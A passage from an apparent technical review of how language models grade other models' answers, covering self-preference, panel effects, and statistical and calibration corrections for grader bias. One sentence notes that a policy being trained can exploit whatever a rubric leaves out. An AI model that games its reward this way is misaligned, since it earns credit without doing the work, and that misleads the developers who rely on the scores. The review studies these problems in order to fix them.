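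The study also has few questions, one model from each of two families, and no human markers, so it shows that the graders agreed with one another, but not that human examiners would agree with them. Most of the answers were good, which left little room for undeserved credit. The six essays scored within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the graders had, so either the essays were equally good or the graders could not tell them apart. The finding that criteria are redundant therefore applies only to questions with a definite answer.

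### Why other rubrics leave room for self-preference

Pombal and colleagues did find self-preference with rubrics, including GPT-5's much greater tendency to overlook failures in its own code. The two studies can both be right, partly because they measured different things. Pombal and colleagues counted grading mistakes only on criteria that an answer had failed, while the examination study compared average scores. Suppose a model's answers deserve 85% of the marks, and as a grader it wrongly awards 20% of the missing marks to its own answers but only 10% to other models'. It is twice as lenient towards itself on failures, but the extra leniency raises its own average by only 0.015, which could easily go undetected with 24 questions.

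The tasks also differ. A programming test specifies what a program must do, but a grader that can't run the program has to trace it step by step to know whether it passes. With an official examination answer, the grader can compare two texts instead. Even on HealthBench, which has no official answers, the shift in a grader's own favour was 4.6 points for GPT-5 but only 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero for Qwen 3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Those last three helped supply the reference verdicts, though, which hides part of any bias. Finding no self-preference in two particular models is therefore not surprising.

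Self-preference also varied with the wording and subject of the criteria. On HealthBench, it was stronger on criteria that penalise a fault and on themes such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker on whether an answer followed instructions. On IFEval, dropping the criteria on which graders disagreed most reduced self-preference. Doing this in training would be risky, because a policy can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

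### Panels

When a panel averages its members' scores, its preference for a feature is the average of theirs. If three graders add 0.6, 0 and −0.6 points for bullet points, the panel adds nothing. If they add 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the panel adds 0.5, and so would a panel of thirty graders with the same average preference.

Random errors shrink as a panel grows, but only to the extent that its members err separately. A standard formula expresses this as the number of independent graders that a panel is worth:

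effective graders = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a labelling system for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 across 21 combinations of model and prompt. By the formula, these 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a grader from a new family added more than a new prompt did. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

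Using graders from different families also has limits. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open graders were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the errors they shared. They also warn that when ten graders judge 100 pairs, a significance test that treats the 1,000 votes as separate observations makes the result look far more certain than it is. The test should treat each pair as one observation.

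Graders can share a preference for a particular verdict, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine graders were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these mistakes came from choosing "contradiction" too often, a label that was correct for only 16.5% of items.

In the examination study, reliability was 0.923 with two graders and 0.922 with six, so adding more only protected against an unlucky choice of grader. This fits the study's other results, since graders that compare answers with the same official text tend to give similar scores. Where no such text exists, the quality of a panel's graders matters more than their number. Pombal and colleagues attribute most of their panel's benefit to its better graders and less to its mix of model families.

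An alternative to voting is to have a second model review the first one's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a claim that most people chose a certain option. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and another model read its reasoning and gave the final answer. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three of the four cues. When the cue was the user's opinion, however, accuracy was 64.0% with GPT-4o as the reviewer and 65.5% with no review. GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%, but GLM-5 scored 88.5% when it answered these questions alone, so replacing Qwen with GLM-5 would have worked about as well.

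A model that resists a cue on its own can still be a poor reviewer. When the prompt claimed a majority, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time alone but only 40.0% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning. Choosing the best reviewer for each cue gave 88.4% accuracy overall, against 82.4% for the best single reviewer, but to do this a developer would have to know in advance which bias was affecting the grader.

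### Estimating preferences along with ability

Statistical correction adjusts the results without changing the grader. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a regression that estimates the graders' preferences and the models' abilities together. The framework closely resembles the one Dubois and colleagues described in 2025. The regression predicts each verdict from the models' abilities and from terms for preferences, such as those related to length or model family, and finds the values that best fit all the verdicts. Because it is Bayesian, it combines the verdicts with a prior, which is how plausible each value was considered beforehand, and returns a range for each term. A developer can then set the preference terms to zero and recalculate the results without grading anything again.

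Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, give a version for pairwise comparisons:

log-odds that A wins = g × (ability of A − ability of B) + position + c × length difference + f × family

For each grader, g is its sensitivity, meaning how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdicts. "Position" is its preference for the first answer, c is its preference for longer answers, and f is its preference for answers from its own family. "Family" equals 1 if only A comes from the grader's family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

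On 65,208 verdicts from four public datasets, adding the position term reduced the error in predicting unseen verdicts (the log loss) by 14–23%. The length and family terms reduced it much less. On MT-Bench, the position term also moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 into first place, which agrees with human votes and the earlier reanalysis by Katoch and colleagues.

The regression also shows a problem with the standard remedy for order preference, which is to grade each pair in both orders and average. Averaging removes the advantage of either position, but it makes the grader look less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose a grader picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. An answer that would win 62% of comparisons on quality alone then wins only about 55% after averaging, because position decides most verdicts. This makes the grader look about a third as sensitive as it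 is. In one dataset, correcting for this moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th in sensitivity among 20 graders. A developer who drops the graders that seem least sensitive may be dropping the wrong ones.

If the formula is right and the data can separate its terms, the method's 95% intervals should contain the true win probability about 95% of the time. In simulations where the true probability was known, they contained it 94.4–95.2% of the time. Intervals from a regression without the preference terms contained it 55.3% of the time with the smallest sample and 36.3% with the largest. The rate fell because more data made the intervals narrower around the wrong value.

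### Two explanations for the same verdicts

The data often can't separate the terms. Suppose a grader compares three models, of which only A and C write in lists. On the logit scale, the verdicts put their strengths at 1.0, 0.4 and 0, so A beats B 65% of the time, A beats C 73% and B beats C 60%. At least two explanations fit:

| Model | Writes lists | Strength in the verdicts | Quality if lists earn nothing | Quality if lists earn a bonus of 0.8 |
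|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

In the last column, the bonus raises A's 0.2 back to 1.0 and C's −0.8 back to 0, so every win rate stays the same. Yet A is the best model under the first explanation and B is the best under the second. More comparisons would measure the win rates more precisely but wouldn't help decide between the two explanations.

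*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves this in general. Suppose each item has its own quality and always either has or lacks a feature. Raising the quality of every item with the feature by any amount, and lowering the grader's bonus for the feature by the same amount, leaves every prediction unchanged. The verdicts therefore determine only the sum of quality and bonus. Varying the assumed bonus and refitting the qualities did not change the fit in any of the study's 48 sets of real verdicts. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but gave no more information about the bonus.

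Unlike other biases, a grader's bias toward answers in a particular position can be separated from its judgment of quality, because the same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in the next. The answer's quality stays the same, so a consistent change in how often it wins must come from the order.

Family preference can be just as hard to separate from differences in model quality. Liu and colleagues give an example with two families, each with one model and one grader, in which every win rate is 50%. The models may be equal and the graders fair, or the first model may be better by 1 on the logit scale, while its own family's grader marks it down by 1 and the other grader favours its own family's model by 1. In a fair comparison, the first model would win 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. A grader from a third family could distinguish the two cases, provided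 it had no preference between the two families.

When the verdicts can't separate bias from quality, regression software still returns an estimate, because the prior selects one of the estimates that fit equally well. The usual prior attributes most of the apparent quality associated with the feature to bias. That is correct only if items with the feature are no better, on average, than items without it. Regressions such as OSCAR, which rate whole models, partly avoid this problem for length because the same model writes both long and short answers. But they give each model a single ability score, so if a model writes longer answers when it has more to say, they attribute some of the extra quality to the grader's preference for length.

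The correction therefore helps or harms depending on the material. The study built sets of 30 answers with known numbers of true and false statements, and added empty elaboration to some at random. With the correction, the share of the five best answers that each of five cheap graders found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points, although only two of these graders had enough data for a significance test to detect the gain. Most of the strongest graders found all five best answers without the correction.

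On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to be better, the same correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. It also slightly worsened results on Nectar, a dataset whose reference rankings come from GPT-4 and may reflect GPT-4's preference for detail. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

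### Adding the missing information

One solution is to have the grader compare a terse and an elaborated version of the same content, and to treat the two as equal in quality. The verdict then reflects the bonus rather than a difference in quality. These counterfactual pairs are used within the ranking instead of in a separate audit. In the study, evidence about the size of the bonus grew steadily as the number of paired texts rose from 8 to 40, but stayed at zero without pairing. The method assumes, as an audit does, that the two versions really are equal in quality.

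A few trusted labels can also show whether a correction is safe. The study applied the correction only if the corrected verdicts matched a small labelled set at least as well as the uncorrected ones. With 10 or more labels, this rule never let through a harmful correction in thousands of trials, although the data can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The rule is cautious, and with 40 labels it allowed the correction in only 59% of the trials where the feature was unrelated to quality.

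### Bias-bounded evaluation

Another approach needs no labels and limits how far a preference can move the scores, instead of estimating its size. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, start from a fixed batch of graded answers. They make a change that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, grade the batch again, and measure how far its scores move. After many such changes, they take the root mean square of the movements, Δ. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The result satisfies

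probability that such a change moves the scores by more than τ ≤ δ

The developer chooses both limits, and the method works only if τ is greater than Δ × √(2/δ). With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be below about 0.035. If the measured Δ is 0.35, the scores must first shrink to about a tenth of their original spread.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, where noise conceals any one person's data. But the theorem here sets a maximum for the noise and no minimum, so an almost noiseless version would also meet its conditions. The guarantee seems to come mostly from shrinking the scores. Shrinking also reduces real differences between models, and it leaves their order unchanged. If a preference has put the wrong model ahead by 0.2 points, shrinking the scores to a tenth leaves it ahead by 0.02. The smaller gap may at least discourage readers from relying on the order.

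On Arena-Hard Auto, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings. This measures how much of the original ranking survived, not whether the new one is more accurate, and Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are correct. Their guarantee covers only the fixed batch, and only the changes that the developer measured or unmeasured changes with no larger effect. It is also defined for a change to one answer at a time, while a model that always writes in lists differs from other models on every question.

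### Multicalibration

With enough human labels, a developer can correct the grader's confidence directly. A grader is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better, people choose the first answer 80% of the time. A grader can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones. Multicalibration requires the grader to be calibrated within many groups of pairs at once.

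*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to model graders. Its method, CaLLM, searches for groups of answer pairs in which the grader is too confident or not confident enough, and adjusts the confidence until the remaining errors are small. It recognises groups from the grader's confidence and from a list of numbers representing the difference between the two answers. For example, one group might be the pairs in which the first answer is longer and the grader is 70–80% sure that it is better. If people chose the longer answer in only 60% of those pairs, the correction lowers the grader's confidence for them to about 60%. A verdict changes only when the corrected confidence crosses 50%.

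The method guarantees that, for every group it can recognise, the average gap between the grader's confidence and people's choices stays below a chosen bound. Nobody has to name the preference, as long as the list of numbers captures the pattern of errors it causes. If the list misses both part of that pattern and part of the group, a bias can remain even when the calibration looks perfect. Supplying the group directly, for example by marking which answer is longer, prevents this.

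The researchers tested the method with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, on five collections of human preferences. The method reduced the largest group error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family, and raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Naming the groups cut the remaining length error by about a third. The results depended heavily on the number of labels. The position error fell to 2.8 points on the largest collection, which has 73,900 pairs, but was still 13.4 points on MT-Bench, which has 709.

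The method treats people's choices as the standard, so if people like long answers more than the designers want, the corrected grader will favor them too. The method also corrects the pattern of errors without showing what caused it, and its guarantee applies only to answers like those in the labelled collection. A developer using it in training would therefore have to refit the correction during the run, just as they would have to repeat an audit. So far, the method handles only pairwise comparisons.

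### How many human labels a grader can save

Labels are expensive, so developers hope to combine a few of them with many cheap verdicts. The usual method has the grader mark every answer and people mark a random sample:

estimated accuracy = grader's average + average of (human label − grader's verdict) on the sample

The second part removes the grader's bias on average, whatever caused it. The number of labels needed for a given precision depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. With unlimited free verdicts, and the best choice of weight for them, it is

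labels needed = labels needed without a grader × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can save more than half the labels.

A simple case shows why. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its grader also makes 100 mistakes. How much the grader helps depends on where those mistakes fall:

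| The grader's 100 mistakes | r² | Labels needed to match the precision of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers and catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 556 |
| It rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 802 |
| It accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 1,000 |

Even in the best case, only half of the 200 answers that the grader rejects are wrong, so people still have to check which ones. If the model failed on only 1% of questions and the grader erred equally often, the best case would need 505 labels. As failures become rarer, the number of labels approaches half of what would be needed without the grader, but never falls below that. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments.

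Correcting a grader's bias can save at most half of the human labels, unless the grader is more accurate than the model it grades. A stronger model can be more accurate, and so can a cheap grader that is given the official answer. When the strongest models do open-ended work, there is no stronger model to grade them and no official answer, so the limit applies.
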